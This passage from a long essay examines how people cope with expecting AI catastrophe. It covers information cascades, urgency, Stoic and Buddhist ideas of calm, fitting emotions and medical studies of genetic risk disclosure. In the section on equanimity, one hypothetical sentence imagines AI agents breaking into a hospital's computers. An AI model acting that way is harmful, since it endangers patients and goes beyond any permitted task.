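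Say the first two people both answer yes. The third can work out that each had evidence for yes. If her own evidence points to no, it cancels out only one of theirs, so she should still think yes is 70% likely. She says yes too, and by the same reasoning so does everyone after her. A newcomer who hears a hundred people agree will be impressed, but only the first two answers added any evidence. If no disaster is near, the first two will both be wrong 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), and then the whole group will be wrong.

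A complacent group can form in the same way if the first two people say no. Real groups also discuss their reasons, which helps a good deal. But people can easily repeat a probability without giving the reasons for it, and someone who hears "50%" from five colleagues may not know that four of them got it from the fifth.

Mowshowitz thinks it very likely that AI will wipe out everything of value if people build AGI reasonably soon, but he tells anyone who is losing sleep over the question, or basing major decisions on it, to work out their own view rather than adopt his. Someone like the content writer would find this advice hard to follow. An easier precaution is to ask people how they arrived at their estimate, and to count as one person all those who got it from the same source.

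Groups can also push people to act on more confidence than they have. Critics sometimes ask people who fear extinction why they still have pensions, implying that the fear isn't sincere. Mowshowitz replies that this confuses thinking the world might end with being sure it will end soon. Most ordinary plans still make sense if the chance of extinction is 20%. He adds that satisfying such critics is a really bad reason to make choices that can't be undone.

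### Urgency and practical judgement

A person can have her credence exactly right and still respond badly to it. Several people have told Salamon that they put parts of their normal lives on hold because AI is an emergency. In 2022 she offered them two principles, in *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?*

The time-scale matters. People can get more done in the short run by skipping meals, sleep and exercise, running up credit card debt or calling in favours, but this leaves them worse off later. Skipping a night's sleep may be right for someone with five hours to deal with a problem, but probably not for someone with a year.

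The second is that it matters how well people know what to do. If you will certainly lose your home unless you pay the mortgage, it may be worth working long hours in a mind-numbing job to pay it. If you don't have a good idea of what would help, it is better to stay healthy, curious and generally capable, because you don't yet know which abilities you will need. Salamon thinks this holds even if the problem is hugely important and time is short.

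She admits that some of her opinions are hard to justify. When she wrote, she would not have been too surprised if the most dangerous period came within a couple of years, or more than thirty years later. Her advice about AI depends mainly on the second principle, because she thinks people have only a poor idea of how to make AI safe. She has seen people wear themselves out over more or less random machine learning internships, which doesn't seem worthwhile to her. She is glad when people work on the obvious experiments, and when they have hobbies and fall in love.

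Salamon thinks an emergency can improve people's lives by waking them up, as a brush with death is said to do. To distinguish this from borrowing from the future, she suggests looking at what happens to their long-term abilities. People who have woken up may exercise more, start difficult conversations and study things that might give them new ideas, while those who are borrowing from the future live on stimulants in unpleasant houses and say they have no time for textbooks.

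Urgency may distort judgement partly because emergencies are attractive. One reader of Salamon's post realised that they were drawn to situations that leave no choice about what to do, because in a fire there is no awkwardness and nothing to weigh up. Declaring an emergency also gets other people's attention quickly, so the reader concluded that real emergencies must be rarer than the number of declarations suggests.

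Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI. She thinks activists often mistake panic for seriousness. New members get frustrated with protests, which take a lot of cooperation and start small. They would rather make a viral video, because one person can do that within days, although its expected effect is low. Some tell her she isn't taking the danger seriously, because her strategy will take three to six years. She has also seen people abandon projects that would have peaked in 2029 and spend months looking for something faster, which turned out to be worse.

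Elmore suspects that some people repeat a three-year timeline to themselves because they could not face a longer struggle. They expect that after three years they will either have won or be dead. She herself feels that refusing to live normally is a way of fighting the threat, and she calls this feeling delusional. The mother in New Hampshire similarly felt that she would be safe if she kept thinking about AI. Both feelings are illusions of control, like the student's belief that her button works the light.

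Elmore is hardly neutral, because her organisation needs people who will stick with slow work. She is also guessing at the motives of people who disagree with her. But her claim about projects doesn't depend on anyone's motives, and readers can check the arithmetic.

Suppose that Ruth's friend Omar gives catastrophe a 50% chance within five years, a far more alarming view than hers. He thinks the risk is the same each year, provided that catastrophe hasn't already happened. If the yearly risk is r, the chance of getting through all five years is (1 − r)^5. Setting this equal to 0.5 gives

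r = 1 − 0.5^(1/5) ≈ 0.13

or about 13% a year. The chance of reaching the end of each year without a catastrophe is then as follows:

| End of year | Chance of no catastrophe so far |
|---|---|
| 1 | 87% |
| 2 | 76% |
| 3 | 66% |
| 4 | 57% |
| 5 | 50% |

A plan that produces results at the end of year three therefore keeps about 66% of its chance of making a difference, while one that produces results at the end of year one keeps 87%. The slower plan is still better if it would do at least about a third more good (0.87 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 1.32). A local group that takes three years to build could easily do that much more good than a video. If the group starts doing some good in its first year, as Elmore expects of her own strategy, it needs less of an advantage.

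Omar's assumption of a steady risk matters, however. His three-year plan would keep only half its chance of success if he thought the whole 50% risk fell in year two, but would lose nothing if he thought it all fell in year five.

Urgency can also spoil personal decisions. Sarah, who writes the blog Longer Ramblings, thinks that people who believe they have very little time treat every opportunity as one of the last, and may later regret money they spent or sex they had. Mowshowitz gives the example of borrowing heavily because the world may end before the debt is due. If the loan is due in 2033 and you intend to repay it, you have to start preparing now, so you gain very little. If you don't intend to repay it, you will be in serious trouble if the world is still here in 2033. Even Omar has a 50% chance of being alive in five years and having to deal with his debts.

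Sarah's solution is to work in what she calls the Fast World, where transformation is a few years away, and to live in the Slow World, where friends who get engaged have decades ahead of them. This may well protect her from rash decisions. But she describes it as a form of denial and says she wants to delude herself as thoroughly as she can, so she stays steady partly by giving up accuracy.

### When hurrying is right

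In the table, catastrophe is something that might cut a plan short. That is the right way for Omar to think about a degree or a pension, but it understates the case for speed in work on the danger itself, because that work can prevent a catastrophe only if it is done before the catastrophe happens.

A safeguard that removed all remaining risk would cut Omar's five-year risk from 50% to 13% if it were ready at the end of year one, a reduction of 37 percentage points. If it were ready at the end of year three, the risk would fall only to 34%, a reduction of 16 points, so the two-year delay would lose more than half of the benefit. The loss would be smaller if the danger would otherwise have continued after year five, since the later safeguard would prevent that part too. An engineer who really could finish such a safeguard sooner by working weekends would have an excellent reason to do so.

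Some opportunities are also brief. A law may pass or fail this spring, or a company may decide this month whether to release a model. Mowshowitz advises people to keep saving, but he says that someone who can improve the outcome by spending money now should weigh the present heavily, because money will have less influence later. He doesn't see many people making that case. The AI Futures Project's latest forecasts imply a much shorter time-scale than the one Salamon described in 2022, so if someone trusts those forecasts, then by Salamon's own first principle that person should now do more.

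A commenter asked Elmore whether her argument meant that nobody should work on the possibility that AI arrives very soon. She asked in reply whether people focused on that possibility were really working on it, or only panicking and talking themselves out of any work that would take too long. If nothing useful can be done within three years, she said, they should do something slower. Her objection does not apply to anyone who has a useful task with a near deadline.

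Such a person still has to decide what to give up, and a short horizon changes that decision less than she might expect. Lost sleep starts to affect her work the next day, and lost friendships probably do so within months. A new degree might take five years to become useful. If she expects the crucial decisions within two years, she can reasonably put off the degree but not sleep.

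## Acceptance without anxiety

Ruth's friend Omar, who gives catastrophe a 50% chance within five years, can decide not to give up sleep for the cause. That doesn't mean he will get any. But some people who share his view, or hold a much darker one, say they have learned to live with it calmly. For that to be true of Omar, he would have to meet five conditions:

1. He believes that catastrophe is likely and near.
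2. He does not avoid the thought.
3. He still cares what happens.
4. He is not persistently anxious.
5. His calm does not depend on a consoling story.

Ruth doesn't meet the first condition, since 20% by 2050 is neither likely nor very near. The second requires only that Omar be able to think about the danger when he has reason to, not that he think about it all day. Caring means he would be overjoyed if the danger passed and would help prevent it if he could. He can meet the fourth condition and still grieve, or feel his stomach drop at bad news. A consoling story is any belief that makes the loss seem smaller or less real, such as the belief that everyone will meet again afterwards.

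Acceptance without anxiety is harder than acceptance alone. Omar could believe in the danger, stop struggling against the thought of it, and still be anxious much of the time.

People who say that someone can accept existential risk without anxiety may mean only that somebody has done it, and a single genuine case would prove them right. If they mean that most people could learn to do it, or that everyone who believes in the danger ought to try, one person's success is very little evidence.

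### Five people who seem calm

Calm people can differ a good deal in what lies behind the calm:

| Person | What other people see | Condition in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A numb expert | He knows the evidence thoroughly and feels nothing about it | Caring |
| A fatalist | He thinks nobody can change the outcome, so he does nothing | Caring, perhaps |
| A believer who never thinks about it | She says 50% if asked, then changes the subject | Not avoiding the thought |
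| A believer in paradise | She expects a catastrophe, followed by a perfect world | No consoling story |
| A calm worker | She spends every weekday on the problem and sleeps well | None, if she is right about herself |

The numb expert may do everything that a caring person does, but he would feel no relief if a treaty removed the danger.

The fatalist is harder to classify. Suppose someone showed him a switch that would prevent the catastrophe. If he ran to press it, he had cared all along and would meet all five conditions, even though he had been wrong to think that nobody could help. If he left it alone because he thought everyone has to die of something, he would fail the third condition.

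C. S. Lewis came close to this second attitude in an essay that has become popular with people who worry about AI. Writing about the atomic bomb, he advised readers to be teaching, playing tennis or bathing the children when it came. Ruby Bloom, who expects AI to destroy everyone he loves within a decade or two, likes that passage but not the reasoning around it. In *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them* (2025), he objects that Lewis treats the bomb as something people can't do anything about, whereas he thinks ordinary citizens have at least some influence over AI. He also objects that Lewis plays down an early death because old age would have killed everyone anyway. Bloom thinks every lost year matters.

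The believer in paradise fails the test even if she is right. Her calm may be reasonable given her faith, but she doesn't think she is about to lose everything, so she can't show us whether someone who does think so can be calm about it. Secular beliefs can offer the same reassurance. One of Bloom's readers expects to survive through "quantum immortality", the idea that some version of him will always be alive in some branch of the universe, though perhaps not happily.

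Even the calm worker may be fooling herself. Bloom suspects that some people who put their chance of success at 3% keep going because, at gut level, they treat it as much higher. If she is one of them, she fails the first condition without knowing it. Working isn't one of the conditions, so a retired man who knows he has no part to play could pass even if she fails.

### What calm people report

In his essay *Being at peace with Doom*, which Bloom quotes at length, Johannes Mayer makes the boldest claim, that a person can be at peace while expecting doom no matter what he does, and can still work hard against it. Mayer says he found this peace when he stopped wanting the doom to go away and stopped "grasping for straws of hope", and that he did so without pushing the thought away or settling for a lesser goal.

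Mayer says the reasoning he uses to choose his actions is separate from the feelings that push him around, so he can calm the feelings without changing the reasoning. He compares his position to playing a video game in which the enemies keep coming until they kill you. People enjoy such games and try hard at them, although nobody can win. He admits that players can see how far they have got, which is much harder with AI. He thinks he learned the skill from meditation, but says he hasn't managed to explain how it works.

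He also argues that anyone who can be at peace in the worst case should be able to be at peace in a milder one. This isn't obvious. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025), Bloom says he feels drawn to raise his estimate of the risk because certainty would be easier to bear, and he suspects that bad news hurts more when he has some hope left to lose. Omar, who puts the risk at 50%, may therefore have a harder time than someone who puts it at 99%.

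Bloom himself describes a much less peaceful feeling. He guesses that the chance of things going well is perhaps 3% or 5%. He had recently become a father when he wrote, and didn't know whether his daughter would live to be a teenager. He compares the feeling to having a loved one with a terminal illness, except that everyone has it.

He allows himself to change an unpleasant emotion only by making his beliefs more accurate or by improving the world. He won't adopt a comforting falsehood, or distract himself so completely that he might as well not believe in the danger. A gratitude journal is probably all right, because it brings good things to mind alongside the bad ones, whereas drugs and addictive video games mostly push the bad ones out. He accepts the feeling but not the state of the world, which he wants to change. He thinks people can tolerate almost any emotion and that fighting it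 makes it worse. So he lets the sadness be there while he eats a good meal or plays with his child, and it often fades for a while.

Bloom seems to meet every condition except perhaps the fourth. He reports a kind of calm that comes from not struggling, but he also expects people who face the danger to feel bad quite a lot of the time. He has also noticed that someone using his method may let a feeling stay in the hope that it will leave, which is still a way of fighting it, though he finds that this sometimes works anyway.

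Journalists sometimes ask Yudkowsky how he is coping with the end of the world. He answers in full in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (Yudkowsky, 2025), describing three methods that he says hardly anyone will be able to copy.

Yudkowsky calls the first being "genre-savvy". He also writes fiction, and he considers a character who goes mad as doom approaches a cliché. He thinks an intelligent character would not worsen his own distress for dramatic effect, so he declines to write himself that way. He says he began doing this at about nine, when he decided that being a clever child did not mean he had to become the brooding wizard of a fantasy series.

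Yudkowsky's second method is to remember that the end of the world isn't about him. He describes someone who believed they were about to build human-level AI, then met him and began agonising over having nearly destroyed the world. He thought this person had found a new way to be the centre of the story. Yudkowsky himself had spent his teenage years trying to speed up self-improving AI. When he saw that this was a mistake, he worked out what had gone wrong and changed his habits, but made no great show of remorse.

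The third is simply to decide to stay sane. He compares this to getting out of bed, which he can do by picturing himself getting up and letting the picture turn into movement. The picture feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan, so he isn't deceiving himself about how likely he is to get up. Likewise, he refuses to hold in mind any picture of himself falling apart as the danger grows. He thinks people who keep telling themselves a breakdown would be natural are more likely to have one.

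But Yudkowsky claims less than the title might suggest. He says he doesn't react to the world ending by doing stupid or dramatic things. That is a claim about his behaviour, and someone could follow all three methods perfectly and still be miserable. He compares some suffering to the pain of touching a hot stove, which nobody can stop by changing what they expect of themselves. He has no simple way to stop such suffering and hasn't looked for one.

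One commenter also thought he had made sanity sound too easy. If your life's meaning depends on leaving something behind, and nothing will be left, avoiding silly behaviour won't tell you how to spend your time.

Nate Soares, who gave the talk at Harvard, offered advice on mood in *Detach the grim-o-meter* (about 2015). He had noticed that readers of his essays on the state of the world assumed he was grim, which he thought was silly. He says many people have an internal gauge of grimness and feel it should match how bad things are. The gauge has only about seven settings, so if it followed the state of humanity, it would be stuck at the top for life. If people adjusted it to show only changes in the world's condition, it would change with events unrelated to their day.

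Soares thinks grimness helps people get through the hard task in front of them. He suggests letting it rise when the work gets difficult and fall when there is a chance to rest, so that someone can be fully resolved to change the world and then enjoy a picnic.

### How much their word is worth

These accounts deserve some trust. Omar knows better than anyone whether he feels anxious at the moment, and if he says he doesn't, we should normally believe him. His calm also doesn't prove that he has quietly lowered his estimate of the risk. *Conviction without self deception* describes a swimmer who feels certain of winning just before a race, and argues that this certainty is a mental stance that people mistake for a belief. A person can change such a stance without changing any forecast.

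It is harder to know how long the calm lasts. Mayer wrote about how he felt on a single day, and warned that it might be a fluke. People are also poor judges of why they feel as they do. The Buddhist talk *The Reality of Emotions* (2007) discusses T. S. Eliot's suggestion that a sense of deep spiritual contentment may come from nothing more than a good dinner. Yudkowsky may be steady because of his methods, or he may already have been unusually steady at nine and later described his temperament as a set of methods.

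We also hear mostly from people who succeeded. If a hundred people try to stop struggling and two find peace, those two are the most likely to write an essay about it. These writers are also connected. Yudkowsky and Soares have worked for years at the same institute, and Mayer and Bloom posted on forums where Yudkowsky and Soares are well known.

Better evidence would come from watching someone over time. Omar might record his mood at random moments for a year and estimate the risk every month, while his wife answered questions about his sleep. If he stayed calm through a frightening news story, kept his estimate near 50% and went on trying to help, that would be strong evidence that he met the first four conditions. For the fifth, we would still have to ask him why he was calm, and he might not know.

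### The Stoic argument

Epictetus, a Stoic philosopher who lived from about 55 to 135 CE, thought that people could be rid of this kind of distress altogether. He didn't set out his case in numbered steps, but his remarks suggest something like this:

1. Some things are in our control and others are not, and a catastrophe is not.
2. Distress about something outside our control does nothing to change it.
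3. The distress harms us.
4. We can give it up.
5. So we should give it up.

*The Enchiridion*, a short handbook of Epictetus's teaching, begins with the first step, which is to separate what is in our power (our opinions, desires and actions) from what is not (our bodies, property and reputations). But many things are partly in our power. Omar can't control whether a law on AI passes, though he may be able to make it very slightly more likely.

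Epictetus has an answer to this in *Of anxiety*, a chapter of his *Discourses*. A musician who is relaxed when singing alone becomes anxious on stage because he now wants applause as well as to sing well, and the applause is up to the audience. Omar could likewise separate writing the best briefing he can, which is up to him, from what the legislators do with it. He can then work as hard as before, so the argument doesn't lead to fatalism.

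For the second step, Epictetus describes travellers who can't sail until the wind changes, and who sit tormenting themselves and checking its direction. Their distress has no effect on the wind, but distress can change what a person does, and sometimes that affects the outcome. If Omar had never been frightened, he might not be writing briefings. A Stoic would reply that Omar can see the reasons for writing them without being frightened. Some people can, but Omar may not be one of them.

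The third step is more convincing for lasting distress than for a brief scare. Epictetus warns in *The Handbook* (the *Enchiridion*) that anyone who tries to avoid disease, death or poverty will be unhappy. Barnard's depression and postponed exams are the sort of harm he had in mind, but a few minutes of fear that lead someone to make a sensible plan are not.

The fourth step causes the most trouble. Epictetus says that people are upset by their views of things, not by the things themselves, and that death can't be terrible, since Socrates didn't find it so. According to the *Broadview Introduction to Philosophy*, modern self-help psychology often draws on this idea, and on the hope that counselling can show people that their distress is unnecessary. But the view Epictetus wants to change is that death is bad. Omar could keep his estimate at 50% and become calm by deciding that it wouldn't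 be terrible if everyone died. He would then risk failing the third condition. If he thinks, after careful reflection, that everyone's death would be terrible, he can't drop that opinion just because it hurts.

Epictetus also believed that God arranges what lies outside our control. A Stoic who is calm for that reason is relying on a consoling belief, even if that belief is true.

Gretta Duleba, who worked as a therapist before joining Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, keeps the first step but leaves out most of the others. Her speech *For every ailment under the sun* takes its title from a nursery rhyme about looking for a remedy if there is one and not minding if there isn't. She considers existential risk mostly beyond one person's control, but for her, accepting this means grieving. When she looks straight at the thought that her three children's lives may be cut short, she can barely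 breathe. The pain peaks and then recedes because her body can't sustain it, and she notices that her children are still here.

Duleba's version suits someone who thinks the danger is real and matters. She promises only to stop people spending their lives avoiding the pain, not to remove it.

### Equanimity and indifference

Yudkowsky says he doesn't trust "Buddhist indifference to bad things" to end well. Buddhist writers have long warned against much the same thing. In *The Path of Purification*, the fifth-century scholar Buddhaghosa lists four attitudes that people should cultivate towards others: loving-kindness, compassion, gladness at other people's good fortune, and equanimity. Each has what he calls a near enemy, a failing that looks like it from outside. The near enemy of equanimity is the indifference of someone who hasn't understood what is going on.

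Suppose that Omar and the numb expert both hear that AI agents have broken into a hospital's computers, and neither shows any distress. If Omar has equanimity, he isn't tormented by the news, but he has taken in what it means for the patients, wishes them well, and will help if he can.

Many people manage something like this at work. A hospice nurse can spend all night making a dying man comfortable, care a great deal whether she succeeds, and not break down when he dies. But in the morning she goes home to a family who are not dying. Omar's family are in the same danger as everyone else, so he needs a steadiness that she may never have needed.

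### Whether fear is the right response

Someone who thinks everyone he loves has an even chance of dying within five years, and isn't frightened, may seem to be missing something. In *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000), the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson explain what that might be. An emotion fits its object, they say, if the object really is the way the emotion presents it, so fear fits whatever is dangerous. Whether the emotion is useful or morally good is a separate matter. A climber's fear on a narrow ledge fits her situation, although it makes her hands shake and she would be safer without it.

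The Stoic argument has a gap. Even if Epictetus shows that distress is useless and harmful, he hasn't shown that it is a mistake. His only reason for calling it a mistake is that death isn't really bad, and most people who worry about extinction don't believe that.

Yudkowsky once held a similar view about fitting emotions. In *Feeling Rational*, he calls an emotion rational if it comes from true beliefs. He applies this to calm too, which would be the wrong response to a hot iron approaching your face. The LessWrong Wiki's *Emotion* recommends trying to feel *fully* whatever emotion fits the facts. Bloom seems to agree. He doubts that he even wants to be at peace, because the world is in a bad state and feeling bad about it seems appropriate. If he stops feeling bad, he would like it to be because the world has improved.

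*Feeling (instrumentally) Rational* replies that only beliefs can be rational in this sense, and that we should judge emotions by what they do for us. Sadness about a high risk can make someone less productive at reducing it and tempt her to talk herself into a lower estimate. *Rational feelings* reconciles the two views by distinguishing whether a feeling is justified as a statement from whether it serves a person's values as a behaviour. Omar's fear can then be both justified and bad for him.

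But even if fear fits, it doesn't follow that Omar has to feel it constantly. Amusement fits a good joke, but nobody has to laugh every time they remember one. A widow who weeps less ten years after her husband's death isn't wrong about what she lost. Fear may also no longer be needed once a person has heeded its warning. *Emotions and Reality* quotes someone who asked what danger their fear was about, committed to avoiding that danger whether or not they felt afraid, and found that the fear mostly went away.

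Fear also can't grow in proportion to this danger. Suppose the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people. At Omar's 50% probability, the expected toll is four billion deaths. The diagnosis that shook Hutchinson gave a friend's spouse a 1% chance of dying, an expected toll of one hundredth of a death. The first toll is 400 billion times larger, but nobody can be 400 billion times as frightened. Soares makes this point with the gauge that has twelve settings.

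The objection is stronger when we think about one child instead of billions of people. If doctors gave Omar's daughter a 50% chance of living five years, we would expect him to be very frightened. The fourth condition allows for this fear, since it rules out only persistent anxiety. A father who was never afraid for her would also meet the condition, but we would want to know more about him.

### Caring about what we can lose

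Epictetus advises people who are fond of a cup to remind themselves that it is only a cup, so that they won't be upset when it breaks. In the same way, he says, a man kissing his wife or child should remind himself that he is kissing a human being, so that he won't be upset if they die.

Many readers find this chilling, and Martha Nussbaum offers a good account of why in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001). She agrees with the Stoics that emotions are judgements. To fear for your child is to judge that someone you can't fully protect matters enormously to your life. The Stoics thought such judgements false, because they believed nothing outside our control is truly good or bad for us. Nussbaum thinks many of them are true. If she is right, a parent can escape fear and grief only by coming to believe that his child matters less than the child really does.

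I find no way around this for anyone who wants to be invulnerable.

But the five conditions don't require Omar to be invulnerable. A mother whose son has just learned to drive knows that a crash would devastate her, but she can still read a book while he is out instead of spending the evening afraid. Duleba is in a similar position for most of the day, and nobody who heard her speak could think she had stopped loving her children.

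### Calm and numbness

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed survivors of the Hiroshima bomb in the 1960s. Many told him they had known people were dying horribly around them and had soon stopped feeling anything. He called this psychic numbing, and later argued that much of the world had numbed itself in a milder way to live with nuclear weapons. From outside, numb people may look like people who have come to terms with the danger. Numb people may not be able to tell the difference either, because numbness isn't painful.

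A serious worry about any report of calm is that the person may be numb. Numbness usually spreads, however, so there are ways to look for it. A person who has shut out his feelings about extinction may find that he also enjoys music and his friends less, whereas Bloom still enjoys his dinner. Another way is to picture the loss in detail, which leaves Duleba hardly able to breathe. If Omar does this on several different days and feels nothing, he should take seriously the possibility that he is numb.

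Some numbing may still be useful for a while. A rescuer who felt every death in full could hardly go on digging. Omar should be concerned if he can't stop being numb when the emergency is over, or if numbness makes him careless about people he could have helped.

### How far anyone can choose

All this may be irrelevant to people who can't control what they feel. Readers of *Feeling (instrumentally) Rational* disagreed about how much control we have. One said that we can decide what to do but not what to feel. Another answered that we can influence our emotions, though not edit them directly. A third reply was that we can influence them only about as much as we can influence what we believe or want, which is very little.

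Yudkowsky calls sanity a "skill issue", by which he means that the problem may have a solution, not that people should feel bad for lacking the skill. He adds that clearer thinking may do nothing for someone whose brain has stopped making enough of some chemical, and that medication is probably the easier answer if it works.

Bloom's advice requires less control, since he wants people to stop fighting a feeling, not to replace it. Even that can go wrong. One of his readers thought that repeatedly going over the danger in the hope of feeling differently about it resembled obsessive-compulsive disorder, and suggested watching painful thoughts drift by instead of concentrating on how true they are. The standard treatment for the disorder is exposure and response prevention, in which patients face the thought that frightens them and practise not carrying out the ritual that usually follows. Bloom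 also recommends this treatment for people who can think only about doom. For someone like the mother in New Hampshire, thinking about doom may itself be the ritual.

*Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (2023), a collection of resources for people who work on AI risk, therefore offers no single method. It suggests that some readers may need to grieve, while others may need to be kinder to themselves or to turn their terror into motivation. If Omar tries several of these and still lies awake, he has done nothing wrong. He may be as honest about the danger as Mayer, and as committed to preventing it. We can't learn from a few essays how many people in his position would eventually become calm, but research on patients with grave diagnoses gives a better idea.

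## What happens to people who learn grave news about their own future

Medical studies have some advantages over surveys about AI or climate change. When a blood test shows that someone carries the gene for a fatal disease, researchers know that her frightening new belief is accurate. They can measure her mood before she hears the result and for a year or more afterwards. In a few trials, they have even chosen at random who hears their result.

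### Testing for Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease destroys brain cells. It usually begins in middle age with involuntary movements, mood changes and trouble thinking, and most people die within about twenty years. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the faulty gene, and nearly everyone who inherits it eventually becomes ill. When testing began in the 1980s, no treatment could slow the disease, and many people feared that bad results would lead to suicides.

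*The Psychological Consequences of Predictive Testing for Huntington's Disease* (Wiggins, Whyte and colleagues, 1992) followed 135 people in Canada's testing programme. Early tests tracked markers near the gene through a family, so they could raise or lower someone's probability of having the gene, and sometimes they gave no useful answer. In the study, 37 people learned that their risk had gone up and 58 that it had gone down, while for the other 40 it stayed the same. Everyone had counselling before and after the test. They also filled in standard questionnaires on distress, depression and well-being beforehand, and again seven to ten days, six months and a year later.

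People who got good news were less distressed at every follow-up than before the test. People who learned that they would probably get the disease showed no significant change at any follow-up, though their distress and depression fell slightly over the year. People whose risk hadn't changed had lower well-being at every follow-up than at the start, and after a year they were more depressed than either of the other groups.

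This fits Bloom's suspicion that certainty would be easier to bear than a bad chance, but it doesn't prove it, because the study didn't assign people to these groups at random. For example, someone who went without a result because she was too frightened to get it may have been coping less well to begin with. With only 37 people in the bad-news group, the study could also have missed a modest rise in distress, though the downward drift in distress makes a large rise unlikely.

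*Do Attachment Style and Emotion Regulation Strategies Indicate Distress in Predictive Testing?* followed 98 people who took tests for Huntington's or for one of two inherited diseases that cause strokes. At the second follow-up, the 33 carriers were more distressed than the 65 non-carriers, mostly because the non-carriers' distress had fallen. On a scale from 0 to 4, the non-carriers' median score fell from 0.28 before the test to 0.19, while the carriers' median rose only from 0.32 to 0.35. The more distressed carriers got somewhat worse. A quarter of carriers scored above 0.56 before the test, and a quarter scored above 0.68 at the second follow-up.

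How soon people expect to fall ill may also matter. CancerNetwork's *How People Respond to Gene Testing for Adult Onset Disorders* reports that the psychologist Ann-Marie Codori found that Huntington's carriers generally reacted worse if they were closer to the age when they could expect symptoms. This suggests that people who expect an existential catastrophe soon may also react worse. Carriers who were married without children also did worse, and Codori warned that group figures can hide why individuals suffer. Some of the married carriers may have been worrying about their spouses.

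### Suicides and psychiatric admissions

An average can stay flat while a few people are badly harmed. Almqvist, Bloch and colleagues (1999) looked for such cases in *A worldwide assessment of the frequency of suicide* by sending questionnaires to Huntington's testing centres. Of 4,527 people who had taken the test, five had killed themselves, 21 had attempted suicide and 18 had been hospitalised for psychiatric reasons, a total of 44 people, or just under 1%. Among those who learned that they carried the mutation, the rate was 2%, according to Alzforum's *Early Onset Familial AD*.

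Alzforum adds that the centres had lost touch with 119 people. If one in ten of them had suffered something similar, the overall rate would rise to about 1.2%.

We can't attribute all of these cases to the news, because Huntington's itself makes suicide more likely. All five people who died already had signs of the disease, as did about half of the other 39. *Incidence of completed suicide and suicide attempts in a global prospective study* (van Duijn, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) describes the risk of suicide in people with Huntington's as notably higher than in the general population.

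Still, the news probably contributed to some cases. Almqvist and colleagues found 13 people without symptoms who had a severe reaction within a year of the test, and 11 of them had received bad news. If half of all results were bad and results had no effect, the chance that 11 or more of the 13 would have received bad news is about 1%. The risk of a severe reaction was higher for people who were unemployed or had had psychiatric problems in the five years before the test.

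Waiting for an answer can be dangerous too. *Critical periods of suicide risk in Huntington's disease* (2005) compares 4,171 people at different stages. Among at-risk people whose examination was normal, 9.1% had suicidal thoughts. The rate was about twice as high among people with slight signs of the disease. According to the study, a definite diagnosis doesn't increase the risk of suicide and may even reduce it. But the study compared different people at each stage, so it can't show how the diagnosis affected any one of them.

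### A randomised trial of Alzheimer's risk

None of these studies shows how the same people would have felt without a test. A trial called REVEAL, which ran in three American cities from 2000 to 2003, came closer. It concerned the gene APOE, one version of which, ε4, raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease without making it certain.

Green, Roberts and colleagues (2009), in *Disclosure of APOE Genotype for Risk of Alzheimer’s Disease*, recruited 162 healthy adults who had a parent with Alzheimer's. They took blood from all of them, then chose 111 at random to learn their result. The other 51 learned only the usual risk for someone of their age and sex with an affected parent. Over the next year the two groups' average scores were almost the same:

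| Questionnaire | Told their result | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (0 to 63) | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Depression (0 to 60) | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| Distress about the test (0 to 75) | 6.9 | 7.5 |

The researchers had decided that a five-point difference would matter to a patient. For anxiety and depression, the results were precise enough to rule out a difference that large, which is much stronger evidence than failing to find a difference.

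These averages include people who got good news, so the results for the 53 people who learned that they carried ε4 are more relevant. They scored 8.5 for distress about the test, compared with 4.8 for the people who learned that they didn't carry it. Scores below 20 don't usually suggest significant distress, and over the year the carriers were not significantly worse off than the people who weren't told their result. But six weeks after the carriers got their results, the trial couldn't rule out a five-point difference between these two groups in distress about the test.

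The carriers were more likely than the others to say that their risk was high and that learning their result had affected them badly overall. So they seem to have believed the news, and minded it, without becoming more anxious or depressed in general. But a mood questionnaire can't show whether they had accepted the risk or were avoiding the thought of it.

People's anxiety and depression beforehand strongly predicted how they felt afterwards. Among those who didn't get a result, some resented it and 16% left the trial, compared with 5% of those who were told.

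Individual reactions were more varied than the averages suggest. *Psychological, behavioral and social effects of disclosing Alzheimer’s disease biomarkers*, a review of 14 studies, includes one that simply asked 76 people how they felt after learning their APOE result:

| Time since result | Carriers who felt depressed | Carriers who felt worried | Carriers who felt relieved | Non-carriers who felt relieved |
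|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8 of 27 | 6 of 27 | 4 of 27 | 36 of 49 |
| 4 months | 5 of 27 | 3 of 27 | 5 of 27 | 30 of 49 |
| 10 months | 4 of 27 | 3 of 27 | 3 of 27 | 34 of 47 |

None of the non-carriers felt depressed or worried at any point. Among carriers, both feelings became less common over time, but four people were still depressed about the result after ten months. Some carriers were relieved, and interviews with REVEAL participants, described in the same review, help explain why. Some carriers in those interviews said they had expected their risk to be even higher, so the result gave them a more accurate and less alarming view of it.

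*Disclosing genetic risk for Alzheimer's dementia to individuals with mild cognitive impairment* reports a newer trial in which the danger was much closer. The memory or thinking of its 114 participants had already begun to decline. The researchers gave all of them an estimate of their chance of developing Alzheimer's dementia within three years, and used the APOE result in the estimates for a randomly chosen group. Including the result plausibly raised anxiety by at most 2.3 points on average, on a scale from 20 to 80. This is better news for Omar than Codori's finding, but both groups had heard that dementia might be near, so the comparison shows only the effect of including the APOE result.

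Mood questionnaires can also miss some of the harm. *Disclosure of Genetic Risk Factors for Alzheimer's Disease to Cognitively Healthy Individuals*, another review, reports that learning one's APOE result could make people rate their memory as worse and do worse on memory tests. A more useful effect was that ε4 carriers were more likely to plan to buy long-term care insurance. The review also notes that distress about a positive result was low, but similar to that of people who tested positive for a mutation that makes a disease certain. If so, people's distress depends surprisingly little on whether a disease is certain or only more likely.

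### People who know that they are dying

Unlike Huntington's carriers, who may have decades of healthy life ahead, people with advanced cancer may have only months. Many of them don't take in their prognosis. In 2012 Jane Weeks and colleagues reported that most of the almost 1,200 Americans they studied, all receiving chemotherapy for advanced lung or bowel cancer, didn't understand that the treatment was very unlikely to cure them.

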